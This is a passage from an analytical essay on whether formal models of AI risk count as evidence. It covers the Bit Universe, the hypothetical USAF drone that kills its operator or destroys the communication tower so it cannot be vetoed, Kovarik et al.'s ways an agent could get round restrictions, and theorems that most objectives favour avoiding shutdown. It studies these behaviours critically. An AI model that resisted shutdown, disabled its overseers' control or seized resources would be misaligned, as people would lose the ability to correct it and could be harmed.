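Theorem 3 covers agents that care somewhat about the human region, but Thorstad objects that the argument here shifts its premises. He points out that most decision-makers should sometimes move resources from one place to another. Such transfers would be alarming if they grew until they permanently disempowered humanity, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

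In the Bit Universe, the agent burns every human bit when the weight is below the threshold. This follows from how the objective is defined. Every human bit counts equally, and every unit of fuel is worth the same elsewhere, so if burning one bit increases the objective, burning each of the others does too.

Thorstad suggests borrowing from ethics an objective that gives priority to whoever is worse off. Suppose people hold four units of resources, and each would earn the agent 3 points more elsewhere than it produces in their hands. If the welfare lost with each unit counts for 2 points, the agent takes all four. If welfare counts for more as people get poorer, so that the losses count for 1, 2, 4 and then 8 points, the agent takes two units and stops. Total plunder in the toy model is therefore partly a result of counting welfare linearly, an assumption less conspicuous than giving it a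 weight of zero.

### Could designers just set the weight high?

Thorstad applies designer neutrality to the Bit Universe. The agent's weights come from outside the model, presumably from its human designers, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares give no reason to suspect that the human region would get a low weight. He expects designers to make that weight large, and thinks "it would be a simple matter for them to do so". The agent would then look for chances to move resources into the human region, which he says is "not obviously a bad thing".

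This is a good point about the burden of proof. Anyone who wants to use the model as a forecast has to explain why the weight would be low, because the mathematics can't show that it would be.

The result is weaker as reassurance. A large weight helps people only to the extent that the quantity it multiplies reflects what is good for them, and in the Bit Universe that quantity is the number of 1s. Thorstad's proposal needs designers who can specify what makes the region good for people, as well as increase the weight.

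The claim that it is "a simple matter" to make an AI care more about people assumes there is a number to raise. The toy model has one, but no one writes such a number into a trained system. Developers may well succeed in giving a trained system a great deal of concern for people, but whether this is simple depends on how training works. The toy model supports the claim that it is simple no better than it supports the claim that the concern will be missing.

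Thorstad suggests simple fixes for the durability problem as well. An agent could estimate the probability γ that humans would judge an act morally non-catastrophic, and multiply the act's score by γ or γ². In the town with perfect machines, cutting off the homes makes 100 tonnes and keeping them lit makes 60. If γ is 0.1 for cutting them off and 1 for keeping them lit, multiplying by γ gives scores of 10 and 60, so the homes stay lit. The agent would cut them off only if doing so made more than 600 tonnes, or 6,000 with γ². He also suggests telling the agent to ignore any act whose γ falls below some threshold, however much aluminium the act would make.

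The weak point is the optimiser's estimate of γ. The optimiser searches for the plan with the best adjusted score, which may be a harmful plan whose γ it has overestimated. Thorstad concedes that much can be said in reply to his suggestions, but points out that the replies go far beyond what the theorems prove. He is right, so the theorems don't settle whether the threat is durable.

According to the wise fool objection, Benson-Tilsen and Soares must either explain why such capable agents would have crude preferences or accept that sophisticated agents could adopt the same limits on trade-offs that philosophers have proposed for people. The usual answer is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. If it holds, an agent could understand every argument against a trade-off without changing how it scores outcomes. The thesis may be correct, but it is a philosophical premise that the modellers assumed.

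### The people the theorems were written for

Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to specify the assumptions under which an agent would trade, amass resources or leave a place alone, because several writers had said that humans would be fine. They write that their theorems "will seem trivial" to readers who already find Omohundro's arguments obvious, and that the model "is not intended to be surprising".

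The best defence against the charge of circularity is that a conditional result is worth having if somebody denies the conditional. A person may accept that an AI might be indifferent to humans and still expect it to ignore them or trade with them. Pointing out what follows from indifference answers that person. Whether the defence works therefore depends on what the opponents believed.

The clearest case is Tipler's *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015), which argues that humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AI systems will have the whole universe to expand into. The AI systems will therefore leave the Earth "and never look back". This argument doesn't depend on their caring about anybody. In terms of the keep-or-drop rule, Tipler thinks that r will be negligible for anything on Earth.

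The same essay suggests that AI systems may take the Moon or Mars apart. If an indifferent agent dismantles Mars, nothing in its objective stops it from moving on to the Earth. The conditional result is a fair reply because it shows what Tipler would have to establish about how hard it would be to strip the Earth or how much matter the agent needs.

But Tipler also argues in the same essay that science depends on the free and non-violent exchange of ideas, and that AI systems will be "born" with this attitude because they could not otherwise adapt to the extreme conditions of space. A theorem that assumes indifference is not evidence against this prediction about their values, because Tipler denies that they will start out indifferent.

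Benson-Tilsen and Soares present Waser and Hall as relying on trade. The underlying economic idea is comparative advantage, which means that two parties can both gain from exchange even if one is better at everything. In an example from the post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a cat video. The person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, which saves the person 10,000 joules. The AI uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers, instead of the 20 it would need to make the video itself.

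The example assumes that each side keeps its own energy. If the AI could seize the person's 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos with them. Trade saves it only 10 joules, so trading is better for the AI only if seizing the energy would use up nearly all of what it gained. Comparative advantage implies that b is positive even for very weak trading partners, but not whether b is larger than r. The regional model is useful because it makes this gap clear.

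Like Tipler, though, Hall also made claims about values. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, he suggests that humans have become better by becoming smarter, and that AI systems will likewise evolve "unselfish genes" and a morality above our own. In the lecture *Ethics for Machines*, printed under the name Storrs-Hall, he argued that if people start an AI with certain moral traits, later AIs will very probably keep them, even when their other motives have changed beyond recognition. So Hall expects w to start above zero and stay there, and none of the paper's theorems contradicts that.

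Waser's slogan that ethics is "an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior" could mean that intelligent systems benefit from cooperating, in which case the model shows when they would stop benefiting. It could also mean that they come to value others for their own sake, but the model has no bearing on that claim.

The defence therefore answers only arguments from incentives, not arguments from values. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation that Soares directed, kept the condition when it announced the paper. According to MIRI's *New paper*, the model illustrates why a very capable agent will almost always take resources from a place it doesn't care about, so long as they are worth more to it than what it uses up to get them. The announcement adds that a system can be a serious risk without anyone giving it an antisocial goal. The result is still useful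 because readers who think that a dangerous machine must hate people can learn otherwise from a model with a weight of zero, but not from one with a hostile objective.

### Where the paper goes beyond its theorems

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their model supports Omohundro's and Bostrom's claims "at least insofar as these simple models apply to reality", and that it does not imply that powerful AI systems are necessarily dangerous. Elsewhere they leave out the condition that the models apply to reality.

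The most important assumption concerns human preferences in the Bit Universe. After showing what the agent does to the human region, "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" states that the inhabitants' preferences are unlikely to be satisfied, because human preferences are "complicated and independent of the preferences of" the agent. The paper cites earlier writing for this claim but does not prove it, and Thorstad objects that it goes largely beyond the paper's results.

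The result depends heavily on the assumption that the agent's preferences are independent of the inhabitants'. Suppose the inhabitants want one particular pattern of 20 bits, and the agent sets all 20 to 1. If the preferences are independent, so that each bit the inhabitants want is as likely to be a 0 as a 1, the chance of a perfect match is about one in a million. If the agent behaves the same way but each bit has a 90 per cent chance of matching, the inhabitants get 18 of their 20 bits on average, and the chance of a perfect match is about 12 per cent.

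An objective written by someone thinking about aluminium may well be nearly independent of what people want. That independence is strange to assume of a system that has learned from an enormous body of human writing and from human judgements of its answers. Such a system's learned goal, if it has one, could still differ from human preferences in ways that matter, and two wrong bits in 20 could be the two that people need to survive. But how far it differs is an empirical question about training, and the paper's argument depends on the answer.

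The paper's conclusion has the same problem on a larger scale. It suggests that powerful AI systems are "by default" likely to have incentives to preserve themselves and amass resources. "By default" is a claim about how often engineers will build something like the agent in the theorems, which maximises a particular kind of score. The theorems don't show how often that will happen.

The paper's practical advice is much closer to what the theorems support. If maximising an objective that leaves people out leads to plunder, designers can avoid building maximisers or choose an objective that gives the right incentives about people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss both. One proposal is an agent that accepts any plan scoring above some threshold instead of looking for the best one. They are not sure this would be safe, because the agent could reliably pass the threshold by building a powerful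 second agent that does maximise.

Thorstad, too, recommends choosing a better objective when he says that designers could raise the weight. He and the modellers agree that the outcome depends on the objective, and that designers should therefore get it right. They disagree about how hard that is. Thorstad considers it simple until someone shows otherwise, while the modellers write that it is "not yet at all clear" how to design systems that reliably avoid the dangerous incentives. Proving more theorems about an agent whose weight is already given could not settle this disagreement.

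### The drone that nobody simulated

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reproduces the Society's original summary of the story. In the story, a simulated AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes told it not to, so it killed the operator. The trainers then taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, and it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using to stop it.

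The story spread widely as news of something a machine had done. On 2 June the Society corrected its account, writing that Hamilton had misspoken and that the simulation was a "hypothetical 'thought experiment' from outside the military" (Tuquero, 2023, *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*). Hamilton added that the Air Force had never run the experiment, "nor would we need to" in order to see that the outcome was plausible. The Air Force also denied running any such simulation. Full Fact could find no details of where the thought experiment came from (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023).

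Hamilton's remark sounds like an excuse, but it is partly correct. Suppose there are ten missile sites, each worth one point, and the operator forbids strikes on four of them. We can write down the scores without simulating anything:

| What the drone does first | Points for sites only | Minus 5 for killing the operator | Points for sites only, and every strike needs a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 6 | 6 | 6 |
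| Kills the operator | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Destroys the tower | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Under the original scoring, the best plan is to silence the operator. The scoring doesn't determine how, since killing the operator and destroying the tower both earn 10. Any penalty for the killing makes destroying the tower the better plan. The penalty puts a welfare weight on the operator's life, but the trainers wanted to protect the operator's control.

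Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the general point with chess. A person playing a far stronger program can't predict its next move but can predict who will win. Similarly, a reader can see which result scores highest without knowing how the drone flies or aims.

The last column shows that the story also assumes that silence counts as permission, which Hamilton's account left out. If the drone may fire only after a "yes", it can earn no points once it silences the operator, so obedience is the best plan. The War Zone raised this problem when it asked whether a drone that needed human approval could have rewritten its own rules. It also asked why the trainers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could have made such attacks impossible.

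Steve Wright, an aerospace engineer quoted in the BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*, described a similar safeguard. Aircraft designers include a second computer, programmed by older methods, that can "pull the plug" when the first one does something strange. Such safeguards limit what the drone can do without changing how it is scored. They would make this threat much less durable in Thorstad's sense, as long as the drone could not disable them.

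Unlike the table, a real run could have shown whether training led the drone to the better-scoring plan, how long that took, and whether the drone still attacked operators in situations it had not met before. A drone that learns by trial and error is not defined as taking the best plan. Training can strengthen attacks on the operator only if the drone attacks at some point during training and collects more points afterwards. If it never tried this, it might have kept obeying for 6 points when 10 were available.

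Even then, the set-up would have mattered. The BBC mentions that people on social media suggested any such test would more likely have been a planned scenario than a drone choosing its actions through machine learning. If somebody had scripted the attack, running the simulation would have been no more informative than adding up the points.

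## What a model must contain before its result counts as evidence

A scripted simulation of a drone attack only works out what its assumptions imply. *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments* (Beisbart and Norton, 2012) argues that this is true of every computer simulation. The paper distinguishes two ways of learning about the world. Discovery requires new contact with the world, as when the physicist Robert Millikan suspended charged drops of oil in an electric field and watched what they did. Inference only transforms what the investigator already knows or assumes. A simulation makes no contact with the thing it simulates, so it has to work by inference, as an argument with a very large number of small steps.

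Some simulations use random numbers, and their results can look like observations because nobody knows the numbers in advance. Beisbart and Norton estimated π/4, the average height of a quarter circle of radius 1, by calculating the height at random points along its base and taking the average. With 100 points they got 0.816, and with 10,000 they got 0.7851, close to the true value of 0.7854. The random numbers could have come from a roulette wheel or a Geiger counter with about the same result, so the estimate provides no information about either device. Likewise, running a model of AI agents ten thousand times from random starting points gives a more precise estimate of what the model implies, but no new information about AI.

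A run can still teach us something, because people do not see all the consequences of their assumptions. Thomas Hales used a computer to solve about 100,000 smaller problems in his proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on the proof and could not confirm all of it. The proof was informative even though its conclusion was implicit in the axioms. In *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments*, Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock (2000) use the title phrase for a simulation whose results follow from its premises, but not obviously. *The computational philosophy* (Mayo-Wilson and Zollman, 2021) goes further and recommends simulations to philosophers as better than thought experiments for some purposes.

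If the circularity charge means only that the assumptions already contained the result, it applies to every simulation, including the good ones. To be a criticism, it must also claim that anyone could have seen the result without the model, or that nobody has good reason to accept the assumptions. The second complaint matters because a run's output describes only the model. The broad definition of simulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* includes the procedures that justify drawing conclusions about the real system from the output, and those procedures need evidence from outside the run.

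### Schelling's neighbourhoods

Around 1970, the economist Thomas Schelling studied a model with two kinds of residents, say red and blue, on a board of squares. Residents are content if at least a certain fraction of their neighbours, say a third, are of their own kind. The others move to an empty square where they would be content.

Nobody in this model wants to live apart from the other kind. If red and blue residents alternate like the squares of a chessboard, everybody is content, because a resident in the middle has four like neighbours out of eight and one in a corner has one out of three. But suppose a red resident has three red neighbours out of eight, and a blue resident replaces one of them. Two out of eight is too few, so the red resident leaves as well, and every other red resident nearby loses a red neighbour. Each departure can lead to more, until the two kinds live largely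 apart. In the version that comes with NetLogo, a free program for building such models, residents who each want at least 30 per cent of their neighbours to be like them end up with about 70 per cent on average.

Schelling's model produced strong segregation from mild preferences, which few people would predict from its rules. The result corrects the natural mistake of inferring from a sharply divided city that its residents must want sharp division. It doesn't show that any actual city became divided this way. Discriminatory laws, income differences or open hostility could have divided it instead, and finding out the cause takes evidence about the city.

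### "Malthus in, Malthus out"

World3 is the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012), it has about 150 equations, which link population, farming, industry, natural resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. It also has more than 400 constants and starting values, which have to come from knowledge of the real world. With the default values, resources run out by the middle of the twenty-first century, and industry, food and population fall steeply. Doubling the resources lets industry grow for longer, but the extra pollution causes a collapse a few decades later.

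Julien and Freeman (1974), in *Malthus in, Malthus out?*, object that pessimistic data and parameters can only produce pessimistic results. (Thomas Malthus was the economist who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow faster than the food supply.) They trace the pessimism to two assumptions, that population and capital grow exponentially and that improvements in one part of the system cause damage in another. The first assumption has a large effect. If output doubles every 20 years, for example, a single, permanent cut of three quarters in pollution per unit of output delays any given level of pollution by only 40 years.

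Some of the constants in World3 had weak support. For example, industrial equipment in the model lasts 14 years on average. Meadows calculated that a lifetime of 21 years would have brought the catastrophe forward to 1970. Since there had been no catastrophe, he concluded that 14 years was probably right, but that follows only if the rest of the model is right.

Freeman's group at the University of Sussex then changed several assumptions at once. They assumed that new technology would open up ocean resources, goods would last longer, people would recycle more, and pollution and food policies would improve. With these changes, population could keep growing until at least 2150. Julien and Freeman say such tests were meant to probe the model, not to make new forecasts, and they accept that collapse is possible.

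Much of the MIT team's defence was already in their book. *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity* (MacNeil, 2025) recounts their argument that a formal model makes assumptions "open to inspection and criticism by all", and their warning that their graphs showed tendencies, not exact predictions. They also wrote that they did not expect revisions to change their broad conclusions much. When the Sussex group complained that the model left out prices, the MIT team answered that the model went directly from scarcity to the social response that prices would have caused. *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976) reports that Jay Forrester, who built the earlier model from which World3 developed, challenged anyone with a better model to present it "in the same explicit detail".

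The point about openness seems right to me, and the Sussex group's own tests support it, because they reran the model with different constants, which nobody can do with an essay. But their optimistic run depends on its assumptions just as much. MacNeil accuses them of demanding precise data from the MIT team and then putting their own faith in technology. The disclaimer about predictions is weaker. The book's main warning is about what will happen if growth trends continue unchanged, but Forrester used his modelling to recommend less investment in industry and food production, and that advice depends on whether the trends will in fact continue.

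American Scientist mentions a later comparison that found that the model's output closely matched data for 1970 to 2000. This gives some support to the model's account of growth, but the collapse in the standard run comes after 2000, so those data could not test it.

A reader can accept all of Schelling's assumptions and still be surprised by the outcome. World3, by contrast, assumes that exponential growth will continue towards fixed limits. It hardly takes a computer to see that such growth must stop, and a reader who doubts the assumption has little reason to expect the collapse. The simulation's less obvious result is that the world grows past its limits and then falls, when it might have levelled off, because some effects arrive late, such as pollution from a factory built years before.

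### Conditions for a model of extinction

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a model must contain before it can inform the dispute over whether virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme, will result in the extinction of humanity". They call this claim the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The version is weak because it covers only unlimited optimisation, which may never be achievable. They take no position on whether the claim is true.

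They explain their method with a rocket. Alice aims it straight at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved before it arrives. A model can be wrong about a great deal and still help them to settle this, but a model in which the Moon stands still is useless. Kovarik and colleagues treat a common argument for extinction in the same way. It has four steps:

1. Attempts to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in physical terms.
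2. An agent with a badly specified goal has an incentive to disrupt its environment, because almost anything can serve as a resource.
3. Extreme disruption kills people, who depend on their bodies and surroundings.
4. Restrictions will not hold a sufficiently powerful agent, because the world offers many ways round them.

They conclude from the first step that "humans", "happy" and "harm" must not be primitive parts of the model. Their extreme example is a model in which the agent has two actions, labelled "help" and "harm". Such a model leaves out the difficulty that the argument is about. Suppose developers tell an AI to maximise the number of smiling humans, and it fills the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiling people. This can't happen in a model that has a variable for the number of smiling humans, because pictures don't raise the variable. The modeller has assumed that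 the specification problem is already solved. Results from a model with primitive labels are therefore weak evidence, whether they suggest that a goal is safe or that it is deadly.

The second step requires an environment in which the agent can modify or dismantle almost anything. Gather Town, a virtual conference site, fails because its many parts are inert. The third step requires outcomes that represent human extinction. Kovarik and colleagues do not think the boat-racing game Coast Runners meets this requirement, even though a player can crash the boat and we could decide that the captain has died.

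For the fourth step, they imagine a robot with orders to stay inside a chalk circle. A model must allow at least one of the ways in which the robot could extend its influence beyond the circle:

- The robot could persuade a person to act for it. This requires other agents that react flexibly, as smart human players do in the negotiation game Diplomacy and the characters in The Sims do not.
- It could build a helper or copy itself. The Game of Life, a grid of cells in which some patterns reproduce themselves, allows copying.
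- It could rub out the chalk, if the restriction is part of the environment. Simple thought experiments about utility maximisers tend to fail here, because they place the utility function somewhere outside the universe.
- It could do something that its designers had not foreseen. Coast Runners meets this condition to a limited degree, because an AI player famously exploited the game by going round in circles.

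Two more conditions apply regardless of the argument. First, the modeller must have tried to make the model reasonably accurate for the matter in question. Chess, for example, meets this condition as a model of the game itself but not as a model of war between medieval kingdoms. Second, for a rigorous theoretical result, an outstanding team of experts must be able to find nearly optimal strategies and prove that they are. This is possible for some variants of poker but not for the real world. A model that fails only the second condition could still be useful for experiments.

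Kovarik and colleagues worry that the last condition conflicts with the others. Everything that makes a model relevant to the argument also makes it harder to solve, and none of the examples they use to illustrate the other conditions is solvable. The alternative is to experiment, but informative experiments might require increasingly powerful AI, which would be the source of any danger. They conclude that extinction by AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not the risk is real.

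They suspect but do not prove that a model meeting all the conditions must be unsolvable, and they deliberately chose several contrived examples. They think it may be possible to avoid this problem by splitting the question into independent parts and giving each a manageable model.

### How two of the models do on the list

Kovarik and colleagues cite Benson-Tilsen and Soares but do not test their model. Here is how the Bit Universe and Growiec and Prettner's growth model seem to me to do:

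| Condition | Bit Universe | Growth model |
|---|---|---|
| The modeller aimed at reasonable accuracy | No, it is an illustration | For production, but not for the AI's goal |
| "Humans" and "harm" are not primitive | No, "human region" is a name for a row of bits | No, human consumption is a single variable |
| The agent can dismantle almost anything | Yes | No, people and their surroundings are not among its resources |
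| Some outcome represents extinction | Only if we read a row of Xs that way | Yes, but the modellers set survival to zero by hand |
| There is a way round restrictions | No | No |
| Experts can find and prove the best plan | Yes | Yes |

Both models are solvable and use primitive labels, as the worry about complexity would lead us to expect. In the growth model, an AI with the goal of human consumption produces human consumption, because the same symbol represents both the goal and what people need. This leaves no way to specify the goal slightly wrong, so the happy scenario depends on what the model assumes as much as the fatal one does.

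The Bit Universe comes a little closer to counting as evidence in the version where the agent overwrites the inhabitants' alternating pattern with 1s, because the agent's measure leaves out something the inhabitants might value. But no quantity in the model depends on whether anyone values the pattern, or on whether anyone is alive.

Neither model, then, can show whether virtually any goal leads to extinction. Benson-Tilsen and Soares asked a narrower question, close to the second step of the argument. For that step, the relevant condition is that the agent can dismantle things, and the Bit Universe meets it. Kovarik and colleagues suggest splitting the argument in this way, although I doubt the parts are fully independent. How much an agent with a badly specified goal disrupts the world surely depends on how the goal is wrong, which belongs to the first step.

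### What a simple model can establish

A model that fails most of the listed requirements can still prove that something is possible. Schelling's board proves that strong segregation can arise among people who don't want it. The regional model proves that the best plan for an agent without hostility can ruin the place where people live. "Possible" here means only that the assumptions are consistent and lead to the result. It doesn't mean that anyone could or would build such an agent.

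A single case is also enough to refute a universal claim. The Bit Universe refutes both the claim that any positive weight on people's welfare will make an agent spare them and the claim that an indifferent agent must destroy them. But one counterexample does not refute a claim about what usually happens, so one harmless goal would not refute the claim that virtually any goal is deadly.

Models can locate thresholds too, and the way a threshold moves is generally more informative than its value. Suppose that region a of the Bit Universe starts with sixteen 0s and the human region with four 1s, each of weight w. If burning a bit yields one unit of energy, the threshold is the familiar 0.5. If it yields three units, the agent can make twelve 1s in region a without human fuel and fifteen with it, and the threshold rises to 0.75. In general, if a burnt bit yields e units and region a is large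 enough to use all the fuel, the threshold is

w = e / (1 + e)

This is because the fuel from each human bit saves the agent from burning an average of e/(1 + e) of a bit in region a. More efficient burning raises the threshold and makes the humans less safe, but the threshold never reaches 1, because each human bit saves less than one bit elsewhere on average. An agent that values the inhabitants' 1s as highly as its own therefore leaves them alone, however good its technology. Few people would notice this when first reading the rules. The formula, like the original 0.5, holds only for this layout.

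A simple model can reveal a mechanism that would be hard to see in a more realistic one. American Scientist gives the example of the Lotka–Volterra predator–prey model, which has two equations and four parameters. When moose are plentiful, wolves multiply, then eat so many moose that the wolves starve and the moose recover. The model shows that both populations can rise and fall in cycles without an outside cause such as the weather, but it can't rule out that weather played a part in a particular forest.

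Finally, modellers can change the assumptions and see which results survive. The biologist Richard Levins made a well-known case for this method, called robustness analysis, in 1966. He argued that all models simplify, but if several models with different simplifications agree, the result probably doesn't come from any one simplification. Collapse holds up poorly across models. *Understanding World Models* reports that computer models of the world produce results ranging from mass starvation to universal prosperity for two or three times the population, and looks for a way to identify the variable that dominates each outcome.

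The threshold in the Bit Universe changes with the fuel supply and the efficiency of burning, and the all-or-nothing plunder depends on counting welfare linearly. But in all these variants, the agent takes the best plan under a hand-written objective. We cannot test that shared assumption by checking whether the variants agree, just as we could not test whether growth is exponential by running World3 a hundred times with different oil stocks.

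## Theorems about most possible objectives

In every version of the Bit Universe, the modeller writes the agent's objective. One way to avoid the charge of circularity is to take a large collection of objectives and ask which action most of them favour. If most of them favour gaining control, the modeller can't be accused of picking aluminium or paperclips to get that answer.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into theorems. They wanted to clarify a dispute between researchers who expect intelligent agents to seek power and others who think this expectation comes from picturing machines as people.

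### Counting objectives

Suppose the town's engineers want to switch the allocator off, and the allocator can either let them or stay on. If it stays on, it can settle the town permanently into one of three states, sending the electricity to the smelter, a glassworks or a computing centre. Being switched off is the fourth possible ending. An objective gives each ending a score, and we can assign the scores 10, 6, 3 and 0 in any order.

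| Objective | Shutdown | Smelter | Glassworks | Computing centre | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scores | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 | Accept shutdown |
| Swap shutdown and smelter | 6 | 10 | 3 | 0 | Stay on |
| Swap shutdown and glassworks | 3 | 6 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| Swap shutdown and computing centre | 0 | 6 | 3 | 10 | Stay on |

Each objective that favours shutdown can be turned into three that favour staying on by swapping scores. There are 24 ways to assign the four scores. Shutdown gets the top score of 10 in six of them and another ending gets it in 18, so staying on is the best action in three cases out of four. The ratio is the same for any four different numbers, and it doesn't depend on adding a term for survival.

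The same swapping works in much larger worlds. For Turner and colleagues, an objective assigns a number to every state of the world, and the agent maximises the average of these numbers over an endless future. They call the objective a reward function, although the agent maximises it directly, as a simulated optimiser does. "Most" objectives favour an action if, among all the rearrangements of any given objective, at least as many strictly favour the action as strictly oppose it. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could remain in some other state, most objectives favour avoiding shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, most objectives favour dodging the nearest ghost, including objectives unrelated to the game's usual points.

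"Power" in the title means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Turner and colleagues measure it, roughly, as the average score an agent could reach from a given position across many objectives. If each ending's score is a random number between 0 and 1, a switched-off allocator averages 0.5 because it has only one possible ending, while an allocator that can choose the best of three endings averages 0.75.

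The proofs cover only optimal agents in worlds with a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues point out that most real tasks also let the agent observe only part of the world, and that in complicated environments "even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal", where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. They expect their main conclusions to carry over to learned policies but don't prove it.

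### Agents that fall short of the best plan

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the counting argument applies to a retargetable decision procedure even if it isn't optimal. A procedure is retargetable if changing its settings, such as its objective, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. If every setting that leads to shutdown has n rearrangements that lead to staying on, with no overlap between them, then at least n times as many settings lead to staying on as to shutdown, and in the town n is 3.

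The theorem covers some procedures that have no goal. For example, a procedure might take a number from 1 to 6 as its setting, accept shutdown if the number is 1, and stay on otherwise. Five of its six settings keep it on, so it "tends to seek power" in the paper's sense. "Seek" here means only that most settings lead to the larger set of outcomes, whether or not anything in the system aims at them. The theorem does not apply to a procedure that accepts shutdown whatever its settings.

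Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training methods are more retargetable. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many deadly traps and few chances to score points. DQN, an early deep-learning method, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the rewards cannot send it elsewhere. A method that can explore three more rooms can reach a sword as well as the key in the first room, and swapping the rewards for the two items changes which one it goes for. They speculate that sufficiently capable methods will, for most rewards, train agents that seek power in the real world. They also list exceptions, including an AI that is aligned with human interests. In a footnote, they warn that reward shapes what a network learns but does not ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations, which is close to Mikulik's point about the red doors.

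### Objectives that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to extend the result to trained agents. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, meaning internal representations of outcomes that it favours or disfavours. Because more than one goal can fit the training rewards, they treat the agent's goal as a random draw from all the goals that fit, each equally likely.

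Suppose the town's allocator trained only on ordinary days and never reached any of the four endings. All 24 ways of scoring the endings then fit its training equally well, and 18 of them favour staying on. Krakovna and Kramar prove more generally that an agent's goal can shift away from shutdown without changing any reward it received in training.

That step looks much less secure for outcomes that training did cover. If the engineers had often switched the allocator off during training and rewarded it for cooperating, swapping shutdown's score with another outcome's would change the training rewards, so the swap would no longer be allowed. Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that shutdown matters most when the system is able to resist it, and that such a shutdown may look unlike anything in training.

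I find the random draw harder to accept. In Mikulik's mazes, "go to doors" and "go to red things" both fit the training. So does "go to doors in the first million mazes and to walls after that", but nobody expects training to produce this third goal as often as the other two. Neural networks learn some patterns far more easily than others. A language model has also already learned from what people have written about machines and off switches, which could push it towards accepting shutdown or resisting it. Krakovna and Kramar replace the assumption that the agent is optimal with an assumption about how training selects goals, and this new assumption needs evidence just as much.

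### Where the modeller's choice returns

A claim about most objectives depends on how much weight each one gets. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they weight every rearrangement of an objective equally when they say "most", although some may be more likely than others in practice. They also grant that designers usually try to specify a good objective, but they reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward the wrong kind of power-seeking.

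Thorstad's objection about designer neutrality applies fully here. The count describes what would happen if designers chose objectives at random. We can infer very little from it about the objectives they actually choose, just as we can infer very little about how often writers produce gibberish from the fact that most arrangements of a word's letters are gibberish.

We can express the disagreement as a number. Suppose that training is k times as likely to produce any particular objective that favours shutdown as any particular one that favours staying on. If an allocator that stays on can reach n endings, then

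chance that it accepts shutdown = k / (k + n)

With three endings, the chance is 25 per cent when k = 1 and 90 per cent when k = 27. With a million endings, k would have to be nine million for the chance to reach 90 per cent.

The designers may not have to deal with the endings one at a time, which would seem hopeless. A rule such as "accept shutdown whatever else is on offer" may be no harder to teach with a million alternatives than with three, and if training can instil it, k grows with n. The theorems supply only n, and most of the dispute about real systems is over k.

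Counting every objective equally also assumes that human welfare has an average weight of zero. If two outcomes differ only in whether the town's residents are well, then for every objective that scores the good outcome higher, swapping the two scores gives another objective that scores it lower by the same amount. Individual objectives may favour the residents' welfare or their ruin, but these preferences cancel out across the collection. The modeller gets this zero by treating all outcomes alike instead of writing it into one objective. Treating outcomes alike is a reasonable way to represent complete ignorance of an agent's goals but, like the assumption of independent preferences in the Bit Universe, it poorly suits a system trained on human writing.

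The modeller also decides what counts as one outcome. In an example from Turner and Tadepalli, the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible actions and will die unless it immediately climbs down a ladder. If we rearrange rewards over the actions, four times as many objectives favour some other action as favour climbing down, so under most objectives the player dies. If we rearrange rewards over the situations in which the player could end up, most objectives favour climbing down, because a living player can reach far more situations. Turner and Tadepalli regard redirecting a system between outcomes as more useful and more worrying than redirecting it between actions.

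The three-in-four figure for the town also depends on treating the smelter, the glassworks and the computing centre as different endings. If the objective depends only on whether the homes are lit, and all three leave them dark, they count as one ending and the figure falls to one in two.

The reverse objection, which divides shutdown into many endings according to what the engineers do afterwards, is weaker because a switched-off allocator can't choose between those endings. They therefore give it no extra way of achieving its objective. The division of outcomes is not entirely arbitrary, since it has to match both what the agent can control and what its objective distinguishes. But only what the agent can control is a fact about the environment.

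### When power predicts behaviour

Even if we assume random objectives, the results may be weaker than the three-in-four figure suggests. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that random desires bias an agent towards some choices but guarantee none, and he questions how strong the biases are. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) reports that Gallow finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires and towards "choices which afford more choices later on", but would not give an agent "better than even odds" of choosing to promote its own survival.

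Even odds on survival are consistent with Turner and colleagues' shutdown theorem. A random objective is equally likely to rank a particular future with the agent above or below a particular future without it. More objectives favor survival than shutdown because a surviving agent has several futures to choose from and a switched-off agent has one. If staying on led to only one possible ending, equal numbers of objectives would favor each.

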